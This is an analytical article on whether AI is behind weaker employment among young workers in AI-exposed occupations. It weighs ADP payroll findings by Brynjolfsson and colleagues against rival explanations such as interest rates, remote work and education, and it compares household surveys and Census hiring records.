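The earlier figures, including the 16% that Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported in November 2025, came from a regression that compares exposure groups within the same firm. This comparison removes any shock that changes all of a firm's exposure groups by the same proportion. Suppose a hotel chain halves its numbers of young accountants and young kitchen staff after a bad year. The lost accounting jobs add to the decline in exposed occupations, so they can affect the kept-pace gap. The regression filters out this loss because the chain's exposed and unexposed jobs both fell by half.

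Measured the same way throughout, the gap grew from 15% to 19% in 11 months. It had taken 32 months to reach 15%, so it is growing at about the same pace as before, or a little more slowly. The phrase "has widened" in the lab's August headline is accurate, but the data don't show an acceleration.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they switched because the kept-pace gap requires no modeling choices, and they disclose that the old measure has become less stable. For the most exposed quintile, the first version estimated a decline of 11.7 log points, or about 11%, a little less than the 13% in its headline. The same rules for selecting firms now give about 5%, which is not statistically significant. For the second most exposed quintile, the estimate is still about 12%. They link this to changes in how they match occupations to exposure scores and fill in missing codes. The within-firm effect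 did not grow from 13% to 16% and then to 19%.

### Fewer hires, not more departures

Payroll data can show whether a group of workers shrank because people left or because fewer were hired. Brynjolfsson and colleagues count a hire when someone appears on a firm's payroll who wasn't there the month before, and a separation when someone disappears from it. They add up hires and separations separately over twelve months and divide each total by the group's employment a year earlier.

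Hiring and separation rates have both fallen since 2022 across age groups and exposure levels. Among young workers, the drop in separations was as large in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed ones, or larger. A wave of AI layoffs would have produced the opposite pattern. Instead, a gap in hiring opened after 2022 between more and less exposed young workers.

Weak hiring shrinks an early-career group quickly because its members age out of it. Suppose a firm employs 100 analysts aged 22 to 25, with 25 at each age, and nobody quits. Each year 25 of them turn 26 and leave the group but keep their jobs, and the firm hires 25 new 22-year-olds. If it starts hiring 20 a year instead, the group falls to 95 after one year and to 80 after four, a 20% drop without any dismissals.

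Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found no meaningful change in the number of people who age out of the group or move to a different exposure quintile. But the data don't distinguish resignations from dismissals, so layoffs could have risen while total separations fell, if resignations fell by more.

### Automation usage and complementary usage

Young workers' employment has done worst in occupations where people hand tasks over to Claude. The dashboard and the paper identify these occupations using the Anthropic Economic Index, in which Claude classifies conversations as automation or complementary use.

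Brynjolfsson and colleagues put overall Claude usage, automation usage and complementary usage into one regression. For early-career workers, a one-standard-deviation increase in an occupation's automation usage is associated with about 10 percentage points less employment growth between November 2022 and June 2026. The estimate is about 4 points for workers aged 26 to 30, and small and not statistically significant for older workers. With newer usage data, the estimate for early-career workers is about 8 points.

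The evidence about complementary usage is weaker. The paper's summary describes employment as "flat or rising" where AI complements workers, but among early-career workers, complementary usage has no statistically significant relationship with employment in either set of usage data. For workers over 40, the relationship is positive but small, at about 2 points per standard deviation. Richardson wrote at the launch that occupations "primed for AI augmentation" had shown more enduring growth, but the lab reported in its own launch note that it found no clear relationship for young workers.

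Occupations with a high share of automation usage also have far more Claude usage overall. Occupations in the group with the highest share average 0.73% of all conversations each, compared with 0.05% in the lowest group. Controlling for total usage in the regression partly addresses this, and excluding occupations with little usage gives similar results. Neither step can fix a timing problem. The main usage data come from a March 2025 release, more than two years after the base month, so they describe how people used AI after much of the divergence had already happened.

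The paper suggests a reason why AI would hurt young workers first. Language models are trained on codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, while tacit knowledge comes from practice. A small OpenAI model scored more than 7,500 job titles for both kinds of knowledge. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, and older workers' employment grew faster in those that rely on tacit knowledge. The result for young workers is not statistically significant after controlling for the share of college graduates in an occupation, so it may only reflect weak employment growth in graduate jobs.

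### Base pay

Brynjolfsson and colleagues find little difference in the growth of inflation-adjusted base pay by age or by exposure to AI, though if employers want fewer young workers in exposed jobs, those workers' pay might fall too.

Average pay can mislead, because a firm that stops hiring juniors is left with longer-serving, better-paid staff. The researchers therefore also looked at people who stayed with the same firm and at new hires. Among those who stayed, base pay grew somewhat more slowly in the more exposed jobs, for older workers as well as younger ones. Among young new hires, starting pay had no obvious relationship with exposure.

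Base pay leaves out bonuses, overtime, commissions, stock and tips. These make up the largest share of income in some of the best-paid exposed jobs, such as software development and finance, and an employer can cut a bonus more easily than a salary. Base salaries in the data have hardly moved, but total pay could have changed without showing up there. The dashboard has no pay charts, so its monthly updates won't reveal a change in base pay either.

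### Women and men

In the dashboard's sample, 65% of early-career women work in the two most exposed quintiles, compared with about 51% of early-career men. Young women's employment has also grown more slowly than young men's within each quintile:

| Early-career workers | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Most exposed, yearly average since November 2022 | −4.5% | −2.5% |
| Least exposed, yearly average since November 2022 | +1.3% | +2.7% |
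| Most exposed, past year | −5.4% | −3.1% |
| Least exposed, past year | −3.6% | +1.1% |

The lab concludes that AI-related differences between women and men come mostly from the occupations they hold. The yearly averages support this, because the most exposed quintile trails the least exposed by similar amounts for both, 5.8 percentage points a year among women and 5.2 among men. More women are affected because more of them have exposed jobs.

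Young women's greater concentration in exposed occupations doesn't explain most of the overall gap in employment growth between them and young men. If the extra 14 or so women in every 100 who work in the two most exposed quintiles were in the least exposed one instead, young women's employment would grow roughly 0.8 points a year faster. Women's employment growth also trails men's within quintiles, by 2.0 points a year in the most exposed and 1.4 points in the least exposed. Occupations may still explain part of this, because each quintile covers a wide range of jobs. In the most exposed quintile, men are more concentrated in technical jobs such as software development. In the least exposed, men tend to do manual labor, while women tend to work in cleaning and health care.

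Over the past year, however, young women's employment fell by 3.6% even in the least exposed occupations, while young men's grew. Women trailed men by more in these occupations than in the most exposed ones, so AI exposure is unlikely to explain the gap.

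## Is AI the cause of the gap in the payroll records?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found the gap, don't claim to have shown that AI caused it. They call their findings "early, descriptive indicators" rather than causal estimates, and the dashboard's page describes its charts as correlations. The researchers still consider AI a plausible cause, and say several popular alternatives don't explain the gap.

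They test those alternatives with a regression that compares occupations and gives large ones more weight. It measures how much early-career employment changed between November 2022 and June 2026 in the most exposed quintile, relative to the least exposed. The main version uses firms with records back to January 2018. Its basic estimate is −0.179, meaning that employment grew 17.9 percentage points less in the most exposed quintile.

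The researchers then add controls, which are other traits of the occupations. With a control for education, for example, the regression compares occupations that employ similar shares of graduates. If adding a control shrinks the estimate a lot, that trait may explain part of the gap.

| Control added | Firms with records since 2018 (standard error) | Firms with records since 2021 (standard error) |
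|---|---|---|
| None | −0.179 (0.036) | −0.193 (0.033) |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −0.178 (0.041) | −0.174 (0.038) |
| Remote work, from job ads | −0.152 (0.046) | −0.185 (0.047) |
| Remote work, from whether the job can be done at home | −0.173 (0.040) | −0.171 (0.037) |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −0.091 (0.053) | −0.059 (0.075) |
| Interest rates, remote work (job ads) and education together | −0.080 (0.057) | −0.051 (0.075) |

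### Interest rates

The Federal Reserve raised interest rates by more than five percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023 (Axios, 2026, *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI*). In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) argue that these increases are the most plausible explanation for the payroll pattern. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI products and so has an interest in the answer.

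Iscenko and Curto Millet base much of their case on timing. Almost half of the decline among young software engineers and customer service workers had already happened by June 2023. OpenAI had opened ChatGPT's model to outside software developers only that March, and it didn't launch ChatGPT Enterprise, with its data-security assurances for companies, until late August. They find it implausible that firms across the country had redesigned their work around the technology by June. Even in the last quarter of 2023, fewer than 10% of large firms told the Census Bureau that they planned to use AI in producing goods or services within six months.

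Job ads began falling even earlier. In a database of 238 million American ads, vacancies in the most exposed quintile peaked in March and April 2022, just as the Fed began raising rates and more than six months before ChatGPT's release. Employment would fall later, as firms stopped replacing people who left. Exposed jobs are also concentrated in industries that the two economists consider especially sensitive to the cost of capital. About 38% of workers in the most exposed quintile are in information, finance or professional services, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed.

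Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply with a measure of how strongly employment in each occupation has responded to past changes in interest rates. Occupations with high AI exposure tend to be less sensitive to rates. Construction, for instance, is very sensitive to rates but has little AI exposure. Controlling for this measure moves the estimate only from −0.179 to −0.178, and the gap appears in occupations with both above-average and below-average sensitivity.

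The nearly identical numbers make that reply look stronger than it is. The measure is based on interest-rate changes before 2020 and mostly captures effects on goods-producing industries, as the researchers acknowledge. It also doesn't distinguish between younger and older workers. The control is therefore evidence against an explanation in which the 2022 increases worked like earlier ones, but the Google economists claim that the 2022 increases hit office work unusually hard.

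### A general slowdown in hiring

Older workers in exposed occupations have not fallen behind, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues use this as a check on other explanations. If demand for an occupation's services had collapsed for a reason unrelated to AI, its 45-year-old workers should have fallen behind too.

But a hiring freeze can shrink the youngest group alone, because workers who age out of it replace those who leave the older groups. Iscenko and Curto Millet imagine an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65. If it stops hiring for a year and lays nobody off, the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by 25%, while the older groups stay the same size. Stable employment among older workers therefore doesn't rule out an ordinary slowdown as the cause of the gap.

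Several economists think that is what happened. The St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) describes a "low-hire, low-fire" labor market in which new entrants struggle because they depend on new vacancies. Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo Global Management makes a similar argument, according to Fortune (2026).

A general slowdown doesn't by itself explain why young people in exposed occupations did worse than other young people. One possible reason is that exposed jobs more often require a degree, so people start them at 22 or later. A warehouse can hire people at 18, and those workers age into the early-career group even if hiring stops. Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond that a similar gap appears among workers aged 18 to 21 and in jobs that don't require a degree. The evidence on the younger group is less reliable because the sample is smaller and its employment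 is more volatile.

Job ads also give the skeptics some support. In the most exposed occupations, ads for junior and senior roles have fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022, and the junior ads stabilized sooner. If AI were replacing beginners in particular, one would expect junior ads to have fallen more than senior ones. But ads and hiring don't always move together. In early 2020, ads fell more in exposed occupations than in others, while hiring in ADP's records fell less.

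The researchers also point out that the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. This is good evidence against a brief shock, but weaker evidence against a lasting one. A lasting cut in hiring can take four years to show up fully in early-career employment, so a single drop in 2022 could still be widening the gap in early 2026, although job changes among young workers would shorten that time. The continued widening shows that hiring in exposed occupations hasn't recovered, but not that it is getting worse. If the gap is still growing in 2027, a drop in 2022 will no longer be a good explanation.

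### Technology firms and the research tax change

Technology firms hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back in 2022 and 2023. A tax change that took effect in 2022 also stopped firms from immediately deducting research spending, including spending on software development. This made new programmers more expensive in the short run, regardless of AI.

Neither explanation accounts for much of the gap, because little of it comes from technology jobs. Among firms with records since 2021, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate the gap at −0.193 for all occupations and −0.190 without computer occupations. Leaving out firms in information and computer systems design instead gives −0.166, so the technology industry accounts for about a seventh of the estimate.

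### Remote work

In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue that remote work has made beginners less attractive to employers because they are harder to supervise from a distance and learn more slowly. They cite research on software engineers that found sitting near co-workers increased the feedback they received by 18.3%.

The effects of remote work are easy to mistake for those of AI in this kind of data, because occupations more exposed to AI also tend to offer more remote work. Lambert and Schindler score each occupation by the share of its job ads in 2021 and 2022 that offered at least one day of remote work. Across 683 occupations, the rank correlation between this score and AI exposure is 0.77. Software developers rank near the top on both measures, and electricians and janitors rank near the bottom.

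The two economists use 243 million new hires, mostly from LinkedIn profiles, and 407 million job ads from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. AI exposure alone predicts a fall in the share of new hires who are junior. When they consider AI exposure and remote work together, the AI effect shrinks by about 70% and the remote-work effect by only about 16%. In the job ads, where the measure is the share of jobs open to people with three years' experience or less, the estimated effect of AI changes sign.

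Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran nearly the same analysis on ADP's records and got the opposite result. The table shows the change in the junior share of new hires, in percentage points, for a one-standard-deviation increase in each score.

| Estimate | Online résumés, 2023–2025 compared with 2017–2019 | ADP records, 2025 compared with 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| AI exposure alone | −1.34 | −1.06 |
| AI exposure, controlling for remote work | −0.41 | −1.52 |
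| Remote work alone | −1.69 | −0.32 |
| Remote work, controlling for AI exposure | −1.42 | +0.59 |

The Stanford researchers attribute the disagreement to the samples, since the specifications are "identical". But they note another difference in a footnote. Lambert and Schindler define a junior hire by the seniority of the position, judged from the job title and work history, whereas the replication uses the worker's age. If a firm fills its entry-level jobs with 30-year-olds instead of 23-year-olds, the junior share falls when measured by age but not when measured by seniority.

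The samples also differ. ADP's records are American and come from a fixed set of mostly larger firms, while the résumés cover four countries and depend on people keeping their profiles up to date. The difference in countries is unlikely to be the main reason, because the remote-work effect on new hires is negative and statistically significant in each of the four.

The replication's estimates for earlier years also make its 2025 figures harder to interpret. With remote work included, the AI estimate was already −0.64 in 2022, a year that was almost over when ChatGPT came out. It was −0.59 in 2018, so 2019 may have been an unusually good year for young people in exposed occupations, which would make every later year look worse by comparison.

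In the main payroll regression, adding the job-ad measure of remote work shrinks the estimate from −0.179 to −0.152. The gap also appears in occupations that people can't easily do from home, including AI-exposed jobs such as bank teller, file clerk and receptionist. This is the best evidence that remote work, or outsourcing to people who work remotely, isn't the whole explanation.

Lambert and Schindler also compare firms that advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 with firms that didn't but had similar exposure to both AI and remote work. The firms with remote job ads later shifted further away from beginners, by about 1 to 1.3 percentage points. Job ads are a more direct measure of remote work than a score based on occupations, but the study had no equivalent measure of the firms' AI use. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that firms that adopted remote work were later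 more likely to adopt AI, so some of the remote-work effect could be an AI effect.

The economist David Deming thinks remote work may have made it easier to use AI in junior jobs. In *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, an article in his newsletter Forked Lightning, he argues that the pandemic split those jobs into routine tasks that machines can read. If he is right, it may be a mistake to try to divide the decline neatly between remote work and AI.

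The timing is also a problem for the remote-work explanation. Remote work spread in 2020, but Lambert and Schindler date the sharp fall in the junior share of hires to late 2022. They suggest that firms changed their hiring only once emergency remote-work arrangements had become permanent. Deming thinks the same chart shows a decline starting in early 2022, which would be too early for ChatGPT to have caused it.

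### Education

Education has a much larger effect on the estimate than any other control. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for the share of an occupation's workers who have a college degree, the estimate shrinks by about half, from −0.18 to −0.09. In the sample of firms with records since 2021, it shrinks to −0.06 and is no longer statistically significant.

Education may be a confounder, meaning something that affects young people's employment and is also correlated with AI exposure. The pandemic disrupted part of the education of people who graduated after 2020. If they learned less as a result, employers might have hired fewer of them even without AI. Exposed occupations employ many graduates, so young people's employment in them would have fallen behind that in less exposed occupations.

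But controlling for education may hide an effect of AI. Language models are good at the codified knowledge that colleges teach, so AI may reduce demand for young graduates in particular. Suppose AI cut young people's employment by 15% in every graduate occupation and had no effect elsewhere. A regression that compared graduate occupations only with one another would find no effect of exposure, because the more exposed ones would have done no worse than the rest.

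Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the estimates with and without the education control as the ends of a range. They prefer the larger estimate if the college share is mostly another measure of exposure to AI, and the smaller one if it mostly reflects separate problems in the graduate job market. The payroll records can't show which interpretation is right.

Splitting the occupations by education helps a little in separating AI from other causes. Where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, young people's employment grew in the least exposed jobs and fell in the most exposed, a difference that poor college preparation is unlikely to explain. But where more than 70% have degrees, employment fell overall, with only small differences between more and less exposed jobs. If AI were the main cause, the most exposed of these jobs should have done noticeably worse than the others. The exposure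 scores may be too crude to show such a difference, because they don't reliably rank one office job against another.

The researchers have become more cautious about ruling out worse education as the cause. In November 2025 Brynjolfsson and colleagues said that the pattern held in occupations with many graduates and in those with few, which suggested that worse education did not drive it. In the August 2026 version, they describe the differences among graduate occupations as "muted" and identify education as the only control that weakens the estimates.

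Some of the weakness may have little to do with degrees or AI. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and Young-adult Jobs* finds that employment rates have grown more slowly for young adults at every level of education than for other workers.

### Before ChatGPT

Frank and colleagues document that AI-exposed jobs were already deteriorating before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge this. If ChatGPT's arrival had opened the gap, more and less exposed occupations should have moved roughly in step until then. Their earlier divergence is known as a pre-trend.

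The payroll records show one too. Taking the position of the most exposed young workers relative to the least exposed in 2018 and 2019 as zero, it changed as follows:

| Date | Relative position, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | 0 |
| Mid-2020 | about +13 |
| November 2022 | about 0 |
| June 2026 | about −17 |

The pandemic "boom" in exposed occupations was partly relative, because hiring fell sharply overall but less in office jobs. That advantage disappeared as other work recovered. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore divide the fall of about 30 points since mid-2020 into 13 points that undid the boom and 17 that took exposed occupations below where they stood before it.

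They argue that a return to normal should have stopped at the pre-pandemic level, which exposed occupations reached in late 2022. Instead, the decline continued for more than three years. This is a strong argument against the idea that the whole gap is an aftereffect of the pandemic.

However, the decline did not speed up when ChatGPT appeared. It was 13 points over the roughly 29 months before the release, or 5.4 points a year, and 17 points over the next 43 months, or 4.7 points a year. The case for AI depends on the decline having continued past the old level, which is a good baseline only if nothing else had changed permanently. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list disrupted education and remote work, alongside AI, as possible causes of a lasting decline.

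They have changed their account of this too. The November 2025 version said that AI exposure had not meaningfully predicted young workers' employment before language models, even during the pandemic.

### Comparing jobs within the same firm

The within-firm regression behind the paper's earlier headline figures filters out shocks that hit all of a firm's young workers equally, regardless of their exposure to AI. The decline also appears later in this regression. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, a February note, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) reported that it becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and concluded that the earlier declines were probably due, at least in part, to factors other than AI.

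That agrees with much of what the Google economists say about 2022 and 2023, but it also makes AI a more plausible cause of what came later. By 2024 firms could buy business versions of the tools and had had some time to learn how to use them. If AI reduced hiring gradually, as contracts came up for renewal and managers planned their next intake of graduates, the effect would be small at first.

The note came out before the August 2026 changes to the data processing. After those changes, the estimated decline for the most exposed quintile is no longer statistically significant under the original paper's strict sample rules. Under much looser rules that include more small firms, the decline is about 7% and is statistically significant. The decline for the second most exposed quintile is about 11%.

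Within-firm estimates are probably sensitive to such changes because they often depend on small groups. Suppose a bank has 40 young employees in the most exposed quintile and five in the least exposed. If a new matching rule moves one of those five to another quintile, the comparison group shrinks by a fifth, even though the bank hasn't hired or fired anyone. Overall employment trends are steadier because they are based on workers at thousands of firms.

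The estimates still suggest that something beyond firm-wide shocks affected young people in exposed jobs. But 7% is well under half the gap in the simpler comparison, so much of that gap may come from differences between firms, although the two samples differ. The second most exposed quintile also now shows a larger decline than the most exposed one, which is odd because AI should have had the most effect where exposure is highest.

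A within-firm comparison can't remove every rival explanation either. Remote work, for example, may have made young analysts less attractive to every firm without affecting demand for cleaners. That would show up in the comparison as a decline in exposed jobs, just as an effect of AI would.

### All the controls at once

With controls for interest rates, education and remote work together, the estimate is −0.080 (standard error 0.057). The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.19 to +0.03, so young people's employment may have grown anywhere from 19 percentage points less to 3 points more in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed.

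The interval includes zero, so the regression doesn't show that exposure mattered after controlling for the other traits. But the interval also includes −0.179, the estimate without controls, so the regression doesn't show that those traits explain the gap. The result therefore doesn't establish that AI had no effect or that it caused an 8-point decline.

The result is this imprecise partly because the data contain few comparable workers. No occupation in the least exposed quintile has more than 35% college graduates, and only two can easily be done from home. To compare accountants with workers in that quintile who are equally educated and can work from home as easily, the regression has to extrapolate from jobs that hardly resemble accounting.

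Using the least exposed quintile as the benchmark also makes the controls look more powerful. The most exposed occupations trail the middle quintile by 16.6 percentage points without controls and by 13.6 points with all of them. The published tables give no standard error for that comparison, so it may be imprecise too. But it suggests that much of the fall from 18 points to 8 comes from the small and unusual group at the bottom of the ranking. That fall is not a reliable measure of how much education and the other traits explain.

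### What the payroll data can attribute to AI

Some of the evidence fits AI better than other explanations. Young workers' employment has done worst in occupations where people hand tasks over to Claude, a pattern that high interest rates or poor schooling would not obviously produce. But the regression that links job losses to automation usage doesn't control for education, remote work or interest rates, so it can't rule out those explanations.

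Brynjolfsson and colleagues also group states by their Claude usage relative to the size of their labor force. In the states with the most usage, young people's employment in the most exposed quintile fell by about 19%, and the decline was smallest in the states with the least. This pattern is consistent with AI being responsible, but it could also arise if the high-usage states had more remote work or more of the industries that cut back after 2022. The comparison doesn't adjust for either.

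The payroll data therefore can't show how many of the missing jobs, if any, are due to AI. They make it unlikely that the technology industry alone explains the decline, which has outlasted the reversal of the pandemic boom. AI is a plausible cause of part of the decline, especially since 2024, but so are remote work and disrupted education. The range of 9 to 18 percentage points that the researchers get with and without the education control is not a range for AI's effect, because it doesn't account for statistical error or the other possible causes.

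More months of payroll records won't fully settle whether AI caused the gap, because the records don't show which employers use AI. ADP also anonymizes the firms, so the Stanford researchers can't add that information from other sources. They can see that a firm has hired fewer young accountants, but not whether it gave its accountants an AI tool.

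## Household surveys and government job statistics

The Canaries Dashboard covers only long-standing ADP clients. If young people are losing ground in exposed occupations across the country, the gap should also appear in official data on the whole workforce. The Current Population Survey (CPS) is the monthly household survey used to calculate the US unemployment rate. The American Community Survey (ACS) covers many more households but comes out only once a year and with a longer delay. The Census Bureau's Quarterly Workforce Indicators count hires and departures using administrative records that link workers to their employers.

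### The Yale Budget Lab's tracker

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, uses the CPS to look for disruption across the whole economy. Martha Gimbel, Molly Kinder, Joshua Kendall and Maddie Lee published its first report on 1 October 2025. They reasoned that if AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the share of workers in the occupations most at risk would shrink. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, the team's own account, reports that the shares of workers in occupations with high, medium and low AI exposure had barely moved in the 33 months since ChatGPT's release. The share of unemployed people who came from exposed occupations had not risen either.

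The tracker also measures how fast the mix of occupations is changing, using what Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* identifies as a dissimilarity index. The standard formula for such an index is:

D = ½ × Σ |share of workers in occupation i now − share in occupation i at the start|

The Σ means to add up the differences over all occupations. Suppose a town has only bookkeepers and nurses. Bookkeepers make up 60% of its workers at the start and 57% three years later, so nurses go from 40% to 43%. Each share has changed by 3 percentage points, so D = ½ × (3 + 3) = 3. This means 3 workers in every 100 would have to switch occupations to restore the original mix. Without the ½, the index would count each switch twice.

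The Yale lab runs the same calculation starting from the arrival of earlier technologies and compares the results. A Brookings review of early research on AI and jobs dates the commercial computer era from 1984 and the commercial internet era from 1996, and describes the pace of change since ChatGPT as similar to the pace in those periods. The Yale lab found the recent pace marginally faster, but the faster change began before ChatGPT came out, so AI may not be the main reason for it.

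The index does not show whether a change comes from occupations growing or shrinking, or what caused it. A boom in nursing can raise it as much as a collapse in bookkeeping. It would stay at zero if every occupation lost a tenth of its workers, or if firms replaced all their 24-year-old programmers with 45-year-old ones.

Even the gap in the Canaries data would move the index by only roughly 0.4 percentage points. The group that shrank, early-career workers in the more exposed occupations, is only about 4% of that sample, and the estimate combines an 11% fall in that group with the growth in young people's other jobs. The Yale researchers acknowledge that their method would show a house burning down but might miss "a small fire starting on the stove."

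At launch the lab promised to monitor the labor market monthly, which is possible because CPS data come out a few weeks after the month they describe. The latest known analysis, dated 14 October 2026, again found no connection between the lab's measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). The mix of occupations had not clearly shifted with AI's arrival.

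These are simple comparisons, so rising demand for graduates, for example, could hide job losses from AI in exposed occupations. A 2026 follow-up from the lab, by Gimbel, Kendall and Nunn, adjusts for differences between exposed and other occupations.

### How few young workers a monthly survey reaches

The CPS samples about 60,000 households a month. That is enough to estimate the national unemployment rate, but only a small share of the people sampled are early-career workers in AI-exposed occupations.

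As a rough assumption, the survey records one employed person per household on average, since some households don't answer and others have several workers. If 7.4% of those people are aged 22 to 25, as in the Canaries sample, there are about 4,400 of them, or about 900 in each of the five exposure quintiles if they are spread evenly.

The typical random error in a count of n respondents is about 1/√n, which is 3.3% for 900 people. The usual 95% margin of error is about twice as large. A change between two dates contains the error from both samples, and a gap between two quintiles' changes contains the error from four counts. The margins therefore grow quickly:

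| What a researcher wants to know | Respondents per count | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Size of one early-career exposure quintile in one month | 900 | ±6.5% |
| Change in that quintile since November 2022 | 900 | ±9% |
| Gap between two quintiles' changes | 900 | ±13 percentage points |
| Number of software developers aged 22 to 25 in one month | 36 | ±33% |

The real margins are probably wider, because the CPS interviews neighboring households and several people in the same home, who tend to be similar. A gap of 18 percentage points that took more than three years to develop would barely be detectable, and a further widening of four or five points in a year would not be. Averaging twelve months would reduce the ±13 points to about ±4 if the survey interviewed new people every month, but it interviews the same households repeatedly, so the improvement is smaller.

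Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted between 23 and 48 early-career software developers in the CPS each month, and the figure of 36 is the midpoint of that range. They also counted 30 to 63 customer service representatives and 17 to 41 home health aides. Their estimates of employment in these groups often jump by 20% or more between months. AI could not plausibly cause such jumps, so they must be mostly noise.

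The Yale tracker avoids most of this noise by pooling workers of all ages, but this also masks the decline that payroll records show among young workers. Its finding of stability is good evidence against mass displacement but provides very little information about young programmers.

### Unemployment rates and employment rates

The Economic Innovation Group, a research organization in Washington, has used the CPS to question whether AI is causing young people's job troubles. In 2025 its economists Eckhardt and Goldschlag found that unemployment had risen less in occupations more exposed to AI than in others. The result was broadly the same with several measures of exposure, according to the Brookings review.

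By contrast, more recent work from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak 2026), finds that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among young workers. People in those occupations are taking longer to find new jobs, but they are not losing or leaving jobs any faster.

Slower job-finding can raise unemployment considerably without any extra layoffs. If 1% of workers become unemployed each month and 25% of unemployed people find work, the two flows balance at an unemployment rate of 1/(1 + 25), or 3.8%. If only 20% find work each month, the rate settles at 1/(1 + 20), or 4.8%.

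The two findings may partly reflect different periods, since Kaymak's study came out later. The starting date could also matter. OpenAI's figures, which begin in early 2024, show unemployment rising most in the occupations it classifies as least affected by AI. This and Kaymak's result could both be true if exposed occupations did relatively badly in 2023 but not afterwards. That pattern would weaken the case that AI is responsible. But the studies group occupations differently, so timing is only one possible explanation for the difference.

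Ozimek and Goldschlag, also writing for the Economic Innovation Group, argue that the unemployment rate is the wrong measure for young people because it leaves out those who are neither working nor looking for work. If 80 of 100 young adults have jobs, 5 are looking and 15 are doing neither, the unemployment rate is 5/85, or 5.9%. If three of the five stop looking, it drops to 2/82, or 2.4%, although nobody has found a job. The employment rate, the share of all 100 who are working, stays at 80%.

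Young adults without degrees had disproportionately stopped looking for work, which made their unemployment rate misleadingly low and made recent graduates look worse by comparison. The employment rate had fallen for both groups, slightly more for those without degrees. Excluding people who were still studying made little difference.

Ozimek and Goldschlag conclude that the main unanswered question is why young people of all kinds are falling behind, and they doubt that AI explains it. Some jobs that don't require a degree are vulnerable to AI, but they employ too few young people to explain the trend. Customer service representatives made up 2.7% of employed 22-to-25-year-olds in 2018–2021, and data entry keyers made up 0.2%.

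That is a reasonable objection to blaming AI for all of the weakness in the youth labor market, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect in exposed occupations on top of a general slump. It also doesn't fit well with the Stanford finding that early-career employment in the less exposed occupations grew by about 10% in ADP's records. Young people without degrees hold many of those jobs, and in the CPS they don't seem to have done well.

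*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) is the most recent test using the CPS. It covers the summer of 2026, when a new class of graduates entered the job market. Fairlie and Wu chose that summer partly because 2026 might be the first year in which workplaces used AI widely enough for an effect to show. Recent graduates' unemployment in June, July and August did not spike compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees.

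To account for discouraged workers, Fairlie and Wu repeated the analysis after adding people who said they wanted a job but weren't counted as unemployed. This raised recent graduates' unemployment rate by nearly two percentage points, but the rate still had no statistically significant increase in 2026. They also found some evidence that unemployment was higher in occupations where remote work was more available, which gives a little support to the remote-work explanation.

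Their result makes a large, sudden jump in graduate unemployment unlikely. It is less informative about a moderate one, because three months of the CPS include few recent graduates. It also covers all graduates together, so steady employment among nurses and teachers could hide a bad year for computer science majors.

### Government records of hiring

Administrative records solve the sample-size problem. Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, a Census Bureau working paper, uses the Quarterly Workforce Indicators to track employment among workers aged 22 to 24 by state and industry. In the 20% of state-industry groups most exposed to AI, young workers' employment fell by 12%, after statistical adjustment, over the ten quarters following ChatGPT's release. It stayed stable in less exposed industries.

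As in ADP's records, the main cause was a fall in hiring. The number of young people hired dropped as soon as ChatGPT appeared and stayed low. The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but it can recover without any rise in hiring, because it divides the number of hires by the number of people employed, which also shrinks. Suppose an industry employs 100 young people and hires 40 a year, a rate of 40%. If hiring falls to 32 a year and the young workforce eventually shrinks to 80, the rate returns to 40%, although the industry still hires eight fewer young people a year than before.

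The indicators have no occupation codes, so Tucker has to measure exposure by industry. This counts a bank's security guard as exposed but not a construction company's accountant. If AI affects occupations rather than industries, this mixing should make the measured effect smaller, which makes a 12% decline more striking. But measuring by industry also means that anything that hurt banks, publishers and software firms as businesses could produce the same result. Tucker finds the pattern within most sectors, not only the few that dominate the exposed group, so a problem specific to one or two industries is a less likely explanation.

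Interest rates explain at most part of the decline. Tucker finds that exposed industries are not especially sensitive to unexpected changes in monetary policy, and estimates that such changes could account for up to a quarter of young workers' relative employment losses through mid-2025. This test is more useful than the Stanford paper's control for interest rates, which covers only earlier increases, because it includes those of 2022 and 2023.

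The pre-trends are harder to dismiss. One set of Tucker's estimates compares young workers with older ones, in more and less exposed industries, before and after ChatGPT. This removes anything that affected all ages in an industry equally. The comparison gives some evidence that employment, hiring and separations had already begun to shift around the start of the pandemic. Tucker mentions remote work and rising education levels as possible reasons. But two measures for young workers, jobs gained at growing firms and hires to replace people who had left, dropped suddenly relative to older workers when ChatGPT was released.

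The timing of such a sudden drop only partly supports the AI explanation. The drop coincides with ChatGPT's release, but few employers can have changed their hiring because of a chatbot in its first weeks. In ADP's records, by contrast, the within-firm decline that Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported in February became significant only in 2024. Both sources show that young people in exposed work lost ground, but they differ on when this started.

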